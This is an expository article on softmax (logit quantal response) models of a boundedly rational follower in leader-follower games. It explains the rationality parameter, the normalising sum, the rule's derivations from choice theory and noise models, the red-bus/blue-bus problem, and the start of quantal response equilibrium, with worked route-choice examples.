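# Softmax (quantal response) models of a boundedly rational follower, and learning in games that use them

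## The softmax follower: the choice rule, its rationality parameter and its normalising sum

A quantal response model describes a decision-maker who usually picks a good option but not always the best one. Every option has some probability of being chosen, and better options have a higher probability. In the most common version, which economists call the logit rule and computer scientists call softmax, an option's probability falls exponentially with its loss, so small mistakes are more common than large ones. Economists fit the rule to behaviour in laboratory games, transport planners use it to predict traffic, and security researchers use it to plan defences against attackers who do not calculate perfectly. A softmax follower is a player who sees what another player has committed to and responds by this rule.

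### Leaders, followers and best responses

In economics, a game is a situation in which what each player gets depends partly on what the others do. The number a player gets from an outcome is that player's payoff. A cost is a payoff with the sign flipped, and papers use both terms.

In a Stackelberg game, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a leader moves first and followers respond after seeing that move. For example, a road authority sets a toll, and drivers see it before they choose a road. *Monte Carlo Optimization for Solving Multilevel Stackelberg Games* (2023) uses tolls to illustrate the leader's problem. If the toll is too high, drivers avoid the road, and if it is too low, the road earns little. The best toll depends on how drivers react, so the leader needs a model of how followers choose.

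In the traditional theory, the follower plays a best response, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff (or lowest expected cost) given what the leader does. *A Diagnostic Framework for Implementation Risk in Bilevel Decision Problems* (2026) has a small example with two parallel roads that cost 1.0 and 1.2 before tolls. Everybody takes the first road when its toll is 0.19 and nobody does when it is 0.21, though few traffic engineers would expect a toll change of 0.02 to empty a road. At exactly 0.20 the roads cost the same, so every division of the traffic is a best response and the theory doesn't predict a particular one.

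Leaders can also randomise by playing a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over a player's actions. The follower sees the probabilities but not the action drawn. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses the game below to show why a leader might want to do this. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

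| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays Up, which gives it 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left, and each gets 1. If the leader can instead commit to Down, the follower's best response is Right and the leader gets 2. The leader does better still by committing to Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. Playing Right then gives the follower 0.51 and playing Left gives 0.49, so a perfectly rational follower still plays Right, and the leader gets 2.49.

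At an even split the leader would earn 2.5, provided the follower, who is indifferent, chooses Right. The usual solution concept, strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE), assumes this. An SSE is the leader's best commitment against a perfectly rational follower who breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader's extra half point therefore depends on the follower choosing Right every time, even when its payoff from Right is only 0.02 higher or no higher at all.

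### The rule and a worked example

The logit rule replaces the best response with a probability for each action. For costs it reads

P(a) = exp(−λ c(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−λ c(b)), summed over every available action b.

Here a is one of the follower's actions and c(a) is its cost. The function exp(x) is e raised to the power x, with e about 2.718. The number λ, which is zero or positive, is the rationality parameter. Z is the partition function, a name from physics for the sum of all the exponential weights. When the follower is after payoffs u(a) instead of avoiding costs, the minus sign goes:

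P(a) = exp(λ u(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(λ u(b)).

Setting u(a) = −c(a) turns either form into the other. Several separate lines of theory lead to the exponential. It is also practical because, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) point out in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, it gives a sensible positive probability even when payoffs are negative, which a plain ratio of payoffs does not.

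In a leader-follower game, the follower's cost also depends on the leader's action. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) writes the rule with the leader's action in both the cost and Z. The follower in that paper chooses from a continuous range, such as a speed or a quantity, so Z becomes an integral and P a probability density, but the rule is otherwise the same.

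Suppose a driver has three routes into town, which cost 1, 2 and 4 dollars counting toll, fuel and time. With λ = 1, the weights are exp(−1) = 0.368, exp(−2) = 0.135 and exp(−4) = 0.018, and they add up to Z = 0.522. Dividing each weight by Z gives probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, which add up to 0.999 because of rounding. The table repeats the calculation for λ = 0 and λ = 3.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
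|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, 1-dollar route | 1 | 0.368 | 0.0498 |
| Weight, 2-dollar route | 1 | 0.135 | 0.0025 |
| Weight, 4-dollar route | 1 | 0.018 | 0.000006 |
| Z | 3 | 0.522 | 0.0523 |
| Probability, 1-dollar route | 0.333 | 0.705 | 0.952 |
| Probability, 2-dollar route | 0.333 | 0.259 | 0.047 |
| Probability, 4-dollar route | 0.333 | 0.035 | 0.0001 |
| Average cost paid (dollars) | 2.333 | 1.365 | 1.048 |

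A perfectly rational driver would pay 1 dollar on every trip. A softmax driver's errors cost an average of about 37 cents a trip at λ = 1 and about 5 cents at λ = 3.

The same rule also smooths how traffic on the two parallel roads responds to the toll. With λ = 5, raising the toll on the cheaper road from 0.19 to 0.21 lowers its share of the traffic from 51.2% to 48.8%. Under best response, the same increase lowers it from 100% to 0%.

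### What λ does

At λ = 0 the rule multiplies every cost by zero, so all weights equal 1 and the driver picks a route uniformly at random, whatever the tolls. Chen and colleagues describe the follower at this limit as ignoring the leader's influence entirely. Such a follower is indifferent to cost. A follower who sought out the worst option would need a negative λ, which the literature rules out.

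As λ grows, the probability of every option except the cheapest approaches zero, at a rate that depends on how much worse the option is. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a paper on placing decoys in computer networks, uses the bound that an action worse than the best one by η has probability at most exp(−λη). In the route example, the 2-dollar road is worse by 1, so at λ = 3 its probability cannot exceed 0.0498, and it is actually 0.047. If the two best roads differed by only one cent, a driver with λ = 3 would choose between them almost evenly, 50.7% to 49.3%. Getting the probability of the worse road below 1% would take a λ of about 460. A follower is therefore nearly rational only about differences that are large compared with 1/λ.

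Actions with equal costs get equal weights, so the follower plays them with equal probability at every λ, however large. As λ grows, the logit rule therefore approaches a best response that chooses uniformly among ties, whereas the strong Stackelberg equilibrium breaks ties in the leader's favour. In Conitzer's game, a leader who commits to the even split expects 2.5 under the strong Stackelberg rule, but gets 1.5 against a logit follower, whether λ is 1 or 1,000,000, because the follower plays Left half the time. Rahman and colleagues prove more generally that, as λ grows, the leader's payoff from a fixed commitment tends to the average over the follower's tied best responses, whereas the standard convention assumes the highest.

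For two options, the rule reduces to the S-shaped logistic curve P = 1/(1 + exp(−λx)), where P is the probability of choosing one option and x is its payoff advantage over the other. Goeree and colleagues draw the curve for λ = 0.2 and λ = 2. An option that is better by 5 is chosen about 73% of the time when λ = 0.2 and 99.995% of the time when λ = 2, where the curve is steeper. Both curves pass through one half at x = 0.

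The name "rationality parameter" is slightly loaded, because a low λ may mean that the driver is careless, but it may equally mean that the analyst has measured the driver's costs badly. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives both interpretations of the random part of route choice. It can represent errors in how drivers perceive travel time, or things other than travel time that drivers care about, such as comfort and scenery. A driver who takes the 4-dollar road for the view is not making a mistake, but choice frequencies alone cannot distinguish that driver from one who misread the map, and λ is low in both cases.

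The parameter λ has many other names as well. Experimental economists often call it precision. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, call it the inverse temperature, because physicists use the same formula for the probability that a system at a given temperature is in a state of given energy. Temperature is 1/λ, so a follower chooses almost at random when the temperature is high and almost always takes the best option when it is low. In transport the usual term is "dispersion parameter", which Li, Chen and Jin (2026) use in *DiLLSUE*, a paper on computing traffic flows, even though traffic becomes less dispersed as the parameter rises. Some papers write the rule with the reciprocal of λ, so in an unfamiliar paper it is safer to rely on the formula than on the name.

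### Only differences count, and only in units

Adding 10 dollars to the cost of every route multiplies each weight and their sum Z by exp(−10λ), so the factor cancels and the choice probabilities stay the same. So a flat charge on all routes raises money without changing how people choose between them, as long as staying at home is not an option. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, note that the added constant can even differ from one leader action to another without changing the follower's behaviour or the leader's best plan, provided it is the same across all the follower's actions. Nobody can therefore recover absolute payoffs from a logit follower's choices, only differences between payoffs.

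Programmers routinely use this property to avoid numerical errors. With costs of 1000, 1001 and 1003 and λ = 1, the weights are too small for a standard floating-point number to hold, so they round to zero and the division becomes zero over zero. Subtracting 1000 from each cost first avoids this without changing the choice probabilities.

Multiplying all costs by k, however, has exactly the same effect as multiplying λ by k, because costs and λ enter the rule only as a product. The column for λ = 3 in the table therefore also applies to routes that cost 3, 6 and 12 dollars at λ = 1. Similarly, λ = 1 with costs in dollars is equivalent to λ = 0.01 with costs in cents. If the costs are converted to cents but λ is left at 1, the model predicts that the driver takes the second-best road about once in 10^43 trips.

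Li and colleagues illustrate their model with a junction whose three branches cost 10, 12 and 15, at a parameter of 0.5. Subtracting the lowest cost and multiplying by the parameter gives 0, 1 and 2.5. The same calculation for the driver above, with costs of 1, 2 and 4 at λ = 1, gives 0, 1 and 3. The traffic splits are therefore close: 69%, 25% and 6% in their example, against 71%, 26% and 4% in the one above.

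A value of λ can therefore be interpreted only if the payoff units are known. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, fit the rule to language models that play games and note that λ is measured in units of one over payoff, so rescaling payoffs by s rescales the fitted λ by 1/s. They also report a unit-free version, λ multiplied by the average spread of payoffs in a decision. Other papers standardise payoffs before fitting the rule. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016), which pools data from many experiments, converts every payoff to expected cents, because a point was worth 40 cents in one experiment and a percentage chance of a prize in another. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) rescales the payoffs of its experimental games partly so that estimates of λ are comparable across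 them.

Wu and colleagues quote λ = 7.6 from experiments with people, and a range of 4 to 16 from other experiments, all for payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, if one option is better than another by a tenth of the full range, λ = 7.6 makes it about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen as the other. The ratio is about 1.5 for λ = 4 and about 5 for λ = 16. If the experimenters had scored the same games from 0 to 100, the 7.6 would have been 0.076.

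Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, raise a theoretical objection to the logit rule. In standard utility theory, doubling all of a person's utilities leaves their preferences unchanged. Under the logit rule, with λ held fixed, doubling them makes the person's choices more accurate. They answer that the rule makes sense if people really do play differently when more is at stake. That seems right for money, where "more is at stake" has a plain meaning. It helps less when the payoffs are utilities on an arbitrary scale, since then only the product of λ and the payoff is measurable. Saying that one person has a higher λ than another therefore assumes that a unit of payoff matters equally to both.

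### What Z does

At its simplest, Z turns the weights into probabilities. The weights 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018 have the right proportions but do not add up to 1, and dividing each by their sum, Z, fixes that. Textbooks often call Z a normalising constant. It is the same for all of the follower's actions, but in a leader-follower game it changes whenever the leader's action changes the follower's costs.

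Z also drops out of every comparison between two actions. Divide P(a) by P(b) and it cancels:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(λ (c(b) − c(a))), or, taking logarithms, ln P(a) − ln P(b) = λ (c(b) − c(a)).

The second version is the log-odds identity. At λ = 1 the 1-dollar route is e, or 2.72, times as likely as the 2-dollar route, which is e², or 7.39, times as likely as the 4-dollar route. Each ratio depends only on the two routes being compared, so if the authority closes the 4-dollar route, the other two keep their ratio and split the traffic 73.1% to 26.9%. This makes the rule easy to work with, but it is a strong assumption about people, because it rules out drivers from a closed route switching mainly to the route most like it.

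Finally, Z contains a summary of how good the whole menu of options is. The quantity −ln(Z)/λ is a "soft minimum" of the costs. In the route example it is 0.651 at λ = 1 and 0.984 at λ = 3, and it closes in on the true minimum of 1 as λ grows. Bounds that Gao and Pavel give for the payoff version carry over directly: with n options, the soft minimum lies at or below the true minimum, by at most ln(n)/λ. (They also warn that some authors use the word "softmax" for this summary number instead of for the choice rule.)

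The soft minimum is below the cost of the lowest-cost route because it equals the average cost minus the entropy of the choice divided by λ. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how spread out the probabilities are. At λ = 1 the average cost is 1.365 and the entropy is 0.714, so the soft minimum is 0.651. The entropy term lowers the soft minimum when the follower has alternatives, and it dominates when λ is small. At λ = 0.1 the soft minimum of the same three routes is −8.73. The soft minimum is therefore useful for comparing menus at a given λ, but it should not be read as a cost that a driver incurs.

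The quantity ln Z is very useful as an index. Li and colleagues assign it as a value to each junction in a road network, working backwards from the destination one link at a time. It equals −λ times the soft minimum cost of getting from the junction to the destination. In their toy network, with λ = 1, one junction has a direct link that costs 4 and a two-link route that costs 3. Its value is −2.69, so the soft minimum cost is 2.69, a little below 3. The computer needs only this number from the junction to calculate values for the junctions behind it, so it never has to list whole routes.

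### A response, an equilibrium and a plan

Papers in this area use nearly the same words for different objects. Conitzer's game keeps them apart, here with λ = 5.

A quantal response gives the probability that one player chooses each action, taking the other player's strategy as given. If the leader commits to Up with probability 0.49, Right is better for the follower by 0.02, but under the logit rule the follower still chooses Left 47.5% of the time. The leader's expected payoff is therefore 1.54, rather than the 2.49 it would get if the follower always chose Right.

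In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), both players choose by the logit rule without committing in advance, and each player's probabilities are a quantal response to the other's. In this game, the row player picks Up 99.3% of the time and the column player picks Left 99.3% of the time. The row player earns 1.01, about what she would earn if both players were perfectly rational and moved simultaneously.

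A quantal Stackelberg equilibrium (QSE) is the leader's best commitment against a follower who responds by the logit rule. Only the follower is noisy; the leader knows λ and calculates exactly. In this game, the leader commits to Up with probability 0.21. Right is then better for the follower by 0.58, so a follower with λ = 5 chooses it about 95% of the time, and the leader earns 2.11.

These are hard to tell apart by name. Rahman and colleagues use "quantal Stackelberg equilibrium" for the leader's commitment alone, while *Actions Speak What You Want* (2023) uses it for the leader's policy together with the follower's response. Chen and colleagues, whose follower is just as noisy, call the leader's optimal action simply the Stackelberg equilibrium strategy.

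## Why the rule is exponential: choice theory from 1927, and later derivations

The logit rule comes from psychology. Long before anyone applied it to games, psychologists asked people which of two weights was heavier or which of two lights was brighter, and found that the same person gave different answers on different tries. Several explanations of this inconsistency lead to the same exponential formula. They give the same probabilities for a fixed set of options, but they describe different mental processes, and some predict different probabilities once the set of options changes.

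### Thurstone's fluctuating judgments

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone sought to explain why an observer who repeatedly compares the same two objects does not always give the same answer. He proposed that the impression an object makes varies slightly around a usual value each time someone looks at it or lifts it, and that the observer picks whichever object makes the stronger impression at that moment. Thurstone called the impression a "discriminal process" and left open whether it was mental, neural or chemical.

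He defined his scale so that the impressions of any one object follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). In the simplest version, all objects have the same standard deviation σ and their impressions vary independently. The difference between two impressions then has a standard deviation of 1.414σ, and an experimenter can calculate distances on the scale from choice frequencies. If an observer judges A heavier than B 76% of the time, A lies about one σ above B. The ideal way to estimate such percentages, according to Thurstone's *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, is to have a single observer judge every pair several hundred times.

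When people compare weights, a balance can check the result. Thurstone also wanted to measure things that no instrument can check, such as the quality of handwriting or children's drawings, where the choice frequencies are the only data. He wasn't strongly attached to the normal distribution and suggested that others might try different ones. One alternative gives the logit rule exactly, but the rule was first derived in a different way.

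### Luce's axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce made an assumption directly about choice probabilities, without modeling the impressions behind the choices. Under his choice axiom, the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are available. The logit rule has this property, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

This is enough to pin down the form of the rule. Let v(a) be the probability of option a when everything is on offer, and suppose that none of these is zero. By the axiom, in any smaller menu M,

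P(a from M) / P(b from M) = v(a) / v(b).

Now add up both sides over every a in M. The probabilities on the left sum to 1, which leaves 1 / P(b from M) = Σv(a) / v(b). Turning this upside down gives

P(b from M) = v(b) / Σv(a).

Each option therefore has one positive number, its strength, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total strength on the menu. Four options form eleven menus of two or more. Describing choices from all of these menus takes 17 separate numbers without the axiom but three with it, because only the ratios of the four strengths matter.

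The axiom leaves open how strength depends on payoff. The simplest option is to set strength equal to payoff, but this fails when payoffs are negative. Goeree and colleagues point out that it also makes choices change when the same amount is added to every payoff. If choice probabilities are proportional to payoffs, someone choosing between 1 dollar and 3 dollars takes the smaller sum 25% of the time. If the same person also receives a participation fee of 10 dollars whatever they choose, the payoffs become 11 and 13 dollars, and the figure rises to 46%.

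If adding a constant to every payoff never changes the ratio of two strengths, strength must be exponential in payoff. Suppose v(a) = f(u(a)) for some continuous positive function f. The condition is then f(x + c) / f(y + c) = f(x) / f(y). Setting y = 0 gives f(x + c) = f(x) f(c) / f(0), so adding c to a payoff multiplies its strength by f(c) / f(0). The only continuous positive functions with this property are f(x) = f(0) exp(λx), which are positive even when payoffs are negative. The factor f(0) cancels in every probability, and λ must be positive for better options to be more likely.

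The logit rule follows from Luce's axiom plus the disputable assumption that only payoff differences matter. Goeree and colleagues also give a power version, v = u^λ, in which doubling every payoff leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, but adding the same fee to every option changes them. The power version better describes a shopper who would cross town to save 5 dollars on a 20-dollar lunch but not on a 500-dollar flight.

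If nobody has measured the payoffs independently, the exponential is only notation. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, note that defining u as ln v turns any set of strengths into a logit rule. All the empirical content is then in the axiom.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm's main result is a way to test Luce's rule with incomplete data. Luce's axiom compares a menu with smaller menus inside it, and most datasets contain few such pairs. For example, if an experimenter has choices only from {a, b, c}, {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}, no menu lies inside another, so the original axiom can't be tested. But the rule still restricts the data. If people choose a over d 60% of the time and b over d 50% of the time, a must be 1.5 times as strong as b, and people should choose a 1.5 times as often as b from {a, b, c}. The general condition applies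 to any cycle of options in which each neighbouring pair appears together on some menu. The data fit Luce's rule if and only if multiplying the choice probabilities around each cycle gives the same product in both directions. The condition also covers data in which nobody ever picks some options. A test that works with incomplete data is useful to a leader, who can rarely watch a follower choose from every possible menu.

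### Payoff plus noise

Economists more often derive the rule from random utility, which goes back to Thurstone's picture. The chooser adds a random term ε(a) to the payoff u(a) of each option, independently across options, and takes the option with the highest total. The rule is logit if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, calls the double exponential:

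P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−λx)).

It is a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Yellott credits the result to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley, whose proof Luce and a co-author reported in 1965. McFadden (1972) brought the approach into economics in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*.

Yellott's proof treats the choice as a race between random waiting times, in which the shortest wins. Gumbel noise has the same distribution as −ln(Y)/λ, where Y is an exponential random variable with mean 1, the usual model of the waiting time for an event that can happen at any moment. The chooser picks the option with the largest u(a) − ln(Y(a))/λ. Multiplying by λ and taking exponentials keeps the order, so this option also has the largest exp(λu(a))/Y(a), and therefore the smallest Y(a)/exp(λu(a)).

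Let w(a) be the weight exp(λu(a)). Then Y(a)/w(a) is the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random at an average rate of w(a) per unit of time, and the chooser takes the option whose alarm rings first. The probability density for a's alarm ringing at time t is w(a) exp(−w(a)t), and the probability that another alarm b is still silent then is exp(−w(b)t). Multiplying the density for a by the probabilities for all the other options gives w(a) exp(−Zt), where Z is the sum of all the weights. Integrating over t from zero to infinity gives the logit rule, w(a)/Z.

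The derivation also relates λ to the size of the noise, which has a standard deviation of π/(λ√6), or about 1.28/λ. For the driver choosing between roads that cost 1, 2 and 4 dollars, λ = 1 means noise of about 1.28 dollars on each road, and λ = 3 means about 43 cents. The value of 7.6 from experiments with payoffs between 0 and 1 means noise of about 0.17, or a sixth of the full range.

Z turns up again in the average value of the best option. The highest total is below x only if every total is, so its distribution is the product of the separate Gumbel distributions:

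P(max ≤ x) = exp(−Z exp(−λx)).

This is the original noise distribution shifted to the right by ln(Z)/λ. The noise has a mean of 0.577/λ (0.577 is Euler's constant), so the expected maximum is ln(Z)/λ + 0.577/λ. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978) gives this formula for a much wider family of models. Recentring the noise to average zero removes the 0.577/λ term.

For the driver at λ = 1, ln(Z)/λ is −0.651. With zero-average noise, the road the driver picks therefore seems to cost 65 cents on average, but it actually costs an average of 1.365 dollars. The 71-cent gap arises because drivers tend to pick a road when the noise favours it. The driver really gets this 71 cents of benefit if the noise stands for things drivers care about that the researcher cannot see, as in McFadden's account, but only imagines it if the noise is misjudgment, as in Thurstone's experiments.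 A road authority needs to know what the noise represents to work out whether a new road makes drivers better off.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, say that nobody has a clear economic or psychological reason for assuming Gumbel noise. With two options, the shape of the noise hardly matters, because normal noise gives almost the same predictions as Gumbel noise, and Yellott shows that some other distributions give exactly the same ones. With three or more options, only Gumbel noise gives Luce's rule.

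Yellott offers a reason for using Gumbel noise. Suppose a person choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is instead offered ten identical servings of each. They still get only one drink, so it seems reasonable that the chance of coffee should stay the same. Among models with independent noise, only the Gumbel guarantees this. The best of ten Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw shifted up by ln(10)/λ, and the shift is the same for every drink. The best of many normal draws varies less as their number grows, so multiplying every drink would make the person increasingly certain to choose the favourite. This is a decent argument, though few real choices come in equal multiples, and the model has problems when only one of the drinks is duplicated.

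### Payoff plus entropy

The logit rule also comes out of an optimisation with no noise in it at all. Suppose the chooser picks the probabilities p(a) directly, to maximise the average payoff plus the entropy divided by λ:

Σ p(a) u(a) − (1/λ) Σ p(a) ln p(a), subject to Σ p(a) = 1.

To handle the constraint, subtract μ(Σ p(a) − 1), where μ is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown whose value makes the probabilities add up. Then set the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero:

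u(a) − (1/λ)(ln p(a) + 1) − μ = 0.

Rearranging gives ln p(a) = λu(a) − (λμ + 1). The bracketed term is the same for every option, and the probabilities must sum to 1, so p(a) = exp(λu(a))/Z. Entropy is strictly concave, so this maximum is unique. No probability is zero at the maximum, because the rate at which entropy increases with an option's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Wu and colleagues define the follower's response in their leader-follower game by this optimisation and note that it is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to the payoffs.

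At λ = 1, a driver who always took the cheapest road would score −1 on this objective, because the entropy would be zero. Choosing uniformly at random scores −2.333 + 1.099 = −1.234. The logit probabilities score ln(Z)/λ, or −0.651. The entropy term in that score is worth 71 cents, the same amount that comes from lucky draws in the noise model.

Most authors interpret the term as a penalty for being precise, since it would be odd for a driver to like randomness for its own sake.

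In *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, Mattsson and Weibull model a decision-maker who knows what she wants but must make an effort to avoid mistakes in carrying it out. Their axioms single out a family of effort functions, one of which gives the logit rule. If choosing uniformly among n options takes no effort, the effort of choosing more precisely is (ln n − entropy)/λ, and the highest payoff she can achieve, net of effort, is ln(Z/n)/λ. The choice probabilities do not change, but she no longer gains from having more options of the same kind. At λ = 1, three roads that each cost 1 dollar have a soft minimum cost of −0.10 in the noise model and exactly 1 when effort is measured this way. Mattsson and Weibull list this correction for the number of alternatives as a difference from random utility.

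Matějka and McKay put the cost in a different place. Their chooser carries out decisions perfectly but does not know the payoffs. She has prior beliefs about them and can learn more, at a price of 1/λ for each unit by which she reduces her uncertainty, with uncertainty measured by entropy. One justification is that if she learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each, her bill is proportional to the expected reduction in entropy. She can ask about anything she likes, and her best strategy leads to the choice probabilities

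P(a) = q(a) exp(λu(a)) / Σ q(b) exp(λu(b)).

The new term q(a) is how often she chooses a, averaged over all the situations she thinks possible. If nothing distinguishes the options beforehand, all the q's are equal and the plain logit rule returns. Otherwise, the rule favors the options she usually chooses. Suppose costs vary from morning to morning, and a driver takes three roads 20%, 70% and 10% of the time overall. On a morning when the roads cost 1, 2 and 4 dollars, with λ = 1, the formula gives 43%, 56% and 1%. The driver takes the second road more than half the time, although the first is a dollar cheaper. An analyst who fitted the plain rule to that morning would conclude that the driver prefers the second road.

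The term "free energy" comes from physics, where a system at a fixed temperature settles into the probabilities that minimise its average energy minus temperature times entropy. Replacing energy with cost and temperature with 1/λ gives the same optimisation with the sign flipped. *Path Integral Control and Bounded Rationality* generalises it to a decision-maker who starts from default choice probabilities and uses up a resource by departing from them. This assumes little about the mind, since the resource could be effort, information or computing time.

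More recent work provides other foundations for the rule. Rommeswinkel (2025) drops one of the standard axioms of expected utility, the assumption that mixing an option with itself gives the same option back, so that the process of choosing can have a value of its own. The remaining axioms imply that entropy measures that value. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, obtains logit behaviour in games from a model of people who distrust their own beliefs.

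### What choices cannot tell apart

With one menu and fixed payoffs, we cannot tell from a driver's choices whether he did not check the traffic report, was careless, or likes the view. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, prove an equivalence of this kind between a model with an entropy cost, a model of how the brain represents value, and a set of conditions on choices.

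Changing the situation helps more. If each unit of information reduces a person's payoff by a fixed amount, doubling the stakes makes them gather more information and choose better, exactly as if λ had doubled. Matějka and McKay contrast this with a person who has a fixed capacity for information and already uses all of it. Doubling the stakes then does not change the choices, so the fitted λ halves.

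The theories also differ in what they predict when an option is added. In any random utility model, a new option can never raise the probability of choosing an old one. Matějka and McKay construct a case where it does. A safe option pays 1/2, and a gamble pays 1 in one state of the world and 0 otherwise. That state is so unlikely that finding out whether it holds is not worthwhile, and the chooser always takes the safe option. A third option is then added that wins or loses a large sum depending on the same state. Finding out the state becomes worthwhile, and the chooser sometimes takes the original gamble after learning that the unlikely state holds.

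In the information account, the follower's habits q(a) depend on what the follower expects, and so on the leader's past policy. Weights that a leader estimates under one policy may therefore be inaccurate after a switch to another, even if the follower's tastes and the difficulty of getting information stay the same.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to Luce's axiom came from the economist Gerard Debreu in 1960. In the usual telling, a commuter is indifferent between a red bus and a train and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in color. Luce's axiom keeps the ratio of red bus to train at one to one, and the two buses are equally good, so each option gets probability 1/3. But the color of a bus should presumably not affect how often the commuter takes the train, so a more sensible prediction is 1/2 for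 the train and 1/4 for each bus.

*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives a version with three buses that differ only in colour. A commuter who doesn't care about colour chooses a single bus over the train 60% of the time. With all three buses available, the commuter should take each bus 20% of the time and the train 40%. Under Luce's rule, the commuter would take each bus 27% of the time and the train 18%.

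In the noise model, this problem arises because the noise is independent across options. Whatever makes the red bus attractive this morning, such as rain or a clear road, makes the blue bus attractive too, but the logit rule uses a separate draw for each bus. Together, n identical copies of an option are therefore chosen with the same probability as a single option whose payoff is higher by ln(n)/λ.

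This matters a lot for a follower with many near-identical actions. Suppose a burglar can attack one of two equally valuable and equally guarded warehouses, one with a single door and the other with ten. If the modeller lists doors as actions, the logit rule puts 91% of attacks on the second warehouse, at any positive λ. If the modeller lists warehouses, it puts 50% there. At λ = 7.6, with payoffs from 0 to 1, having ten doors instead of one raises a warehouse's predicted chance of attack as much as an extra 0.30 of payoff would. A defender who relied on the list of doors would move most of the guards for no good reason. The list of doors is the right one, however, if the burglar really does pick a door at random. Continuous choices have the same problem, because a model that gives equal weight to all speeds does not give equal weight to all travel times.

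Nested logit is the standard repair. The modeller sorts similar options into groups, or nests, and lets the noise within a nest be correlated. McFadden's version has a similarity parameter σ between 0 and 1. With one train and two buses, and V standing for λ times the payoff, the train's probability is

exp(V₁) / (exp(V₁) + [exp(V₂/(1−σ)) + exp(V₃/(1−σ))]^(1−σ)).

When all three payoffs are equal, this reduces to 1/(1 + 2^(1−σ)).

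| Similarity σ | Train | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain logit) | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| 0.9 | 48.3% | 25.9% |
| approaching 1 | 50% | 25% |

The bonus for having n copies shrinks from ln(n)/λ to (1−σ) ln(n)/λ, so at σ = 0.9 the bonus for the ten doors is 0.03 instead of 0.30. McFadden developed the model for people choosing homes, where thousands of similar houses in one neighbourhood raise the same problem. He discusses a study of Washington, D.C., that includes such a term, (1−σ) times the logarithm of the number of dwellings in each census tract.

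The weakness is that someone has to choose the nests. Gul and colleagues argue that similarity depends on the chooser rather than on the objects, since a commuter who loves red would not treat the two buses as duplicates. In their alternative, the chooser first picks an attribute by Luce's rule and then picks an option that has it. The analyst infers the attributes from behaviour. Giving "bus" a value of 3 and "train" a value of 2 produces the 60–40 split for any number of buses.

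In Matějka and McKay's model, duplicates cause no trouble as long as the commuter knows beforehand that the buses are the same. The habit terms q for the two buses then add up to what the single bus had. The model also covers partial similarity. Suppose each bus is equally likely to be fast or slow, a fast bus is worth 1 and a slow one 0, and the train is always worth 1/2. The more closely the two buses' speeds move together, the less often the commuter takes a bus, down to half the time when they always match. If exactly one bus is fast every day, the commuter never takes the train and puts all her effort into finding out which bus is fast.

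Mixed logit instead lets tastes vary across the population. Each person follows the logit rule, and the model's prediction is the average over people. Suppose half of commuters value the bus 5 units above the train and the other half 5 units below it, with λ = 1. Adding the blue bus then lowers the train's share only from 50% to 49.5%, because hardly anyone was close to indifferent. Mixed logit can approximate any random utility model arbitrarily closely. But it relies on tastes that differ between people, or within one person from day to day, so the original problem remains for a single follower with fixed tastes. The average also generally has no closed formula, so a leader planning against such a population has to estimate it by simulation.

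## Quantal response equilibrium, 1989 to 1998

A commuter choosing between a bus and a train faces payoffs that are fixed before the choice, but a player's payoffs in a game depend on what the other players do. If all the players choose by the logit rule, each player's choice probabilities depend on everyone else's. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, is the standard way to make these probabilities consistent with one another. They developed it because the equilibrium theory of the time repeatedly failed to predict what people did in laboratory experiments.

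### What Nash equilibrium got wrong

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. In the game below, the row player picks a row and the column player picks a column at the same time. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In every cell, one of the players would gain by switching, so in equilibrium both must randomise. A player who maximises expected payoff randomises only between actions with the same expected payoff. Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. The column player expects 1 − p from Left and p from Right, which are equal when p = 0.5. The row player expects 9q from Up and 1 − q from Down, which are equal when q = 0.1.

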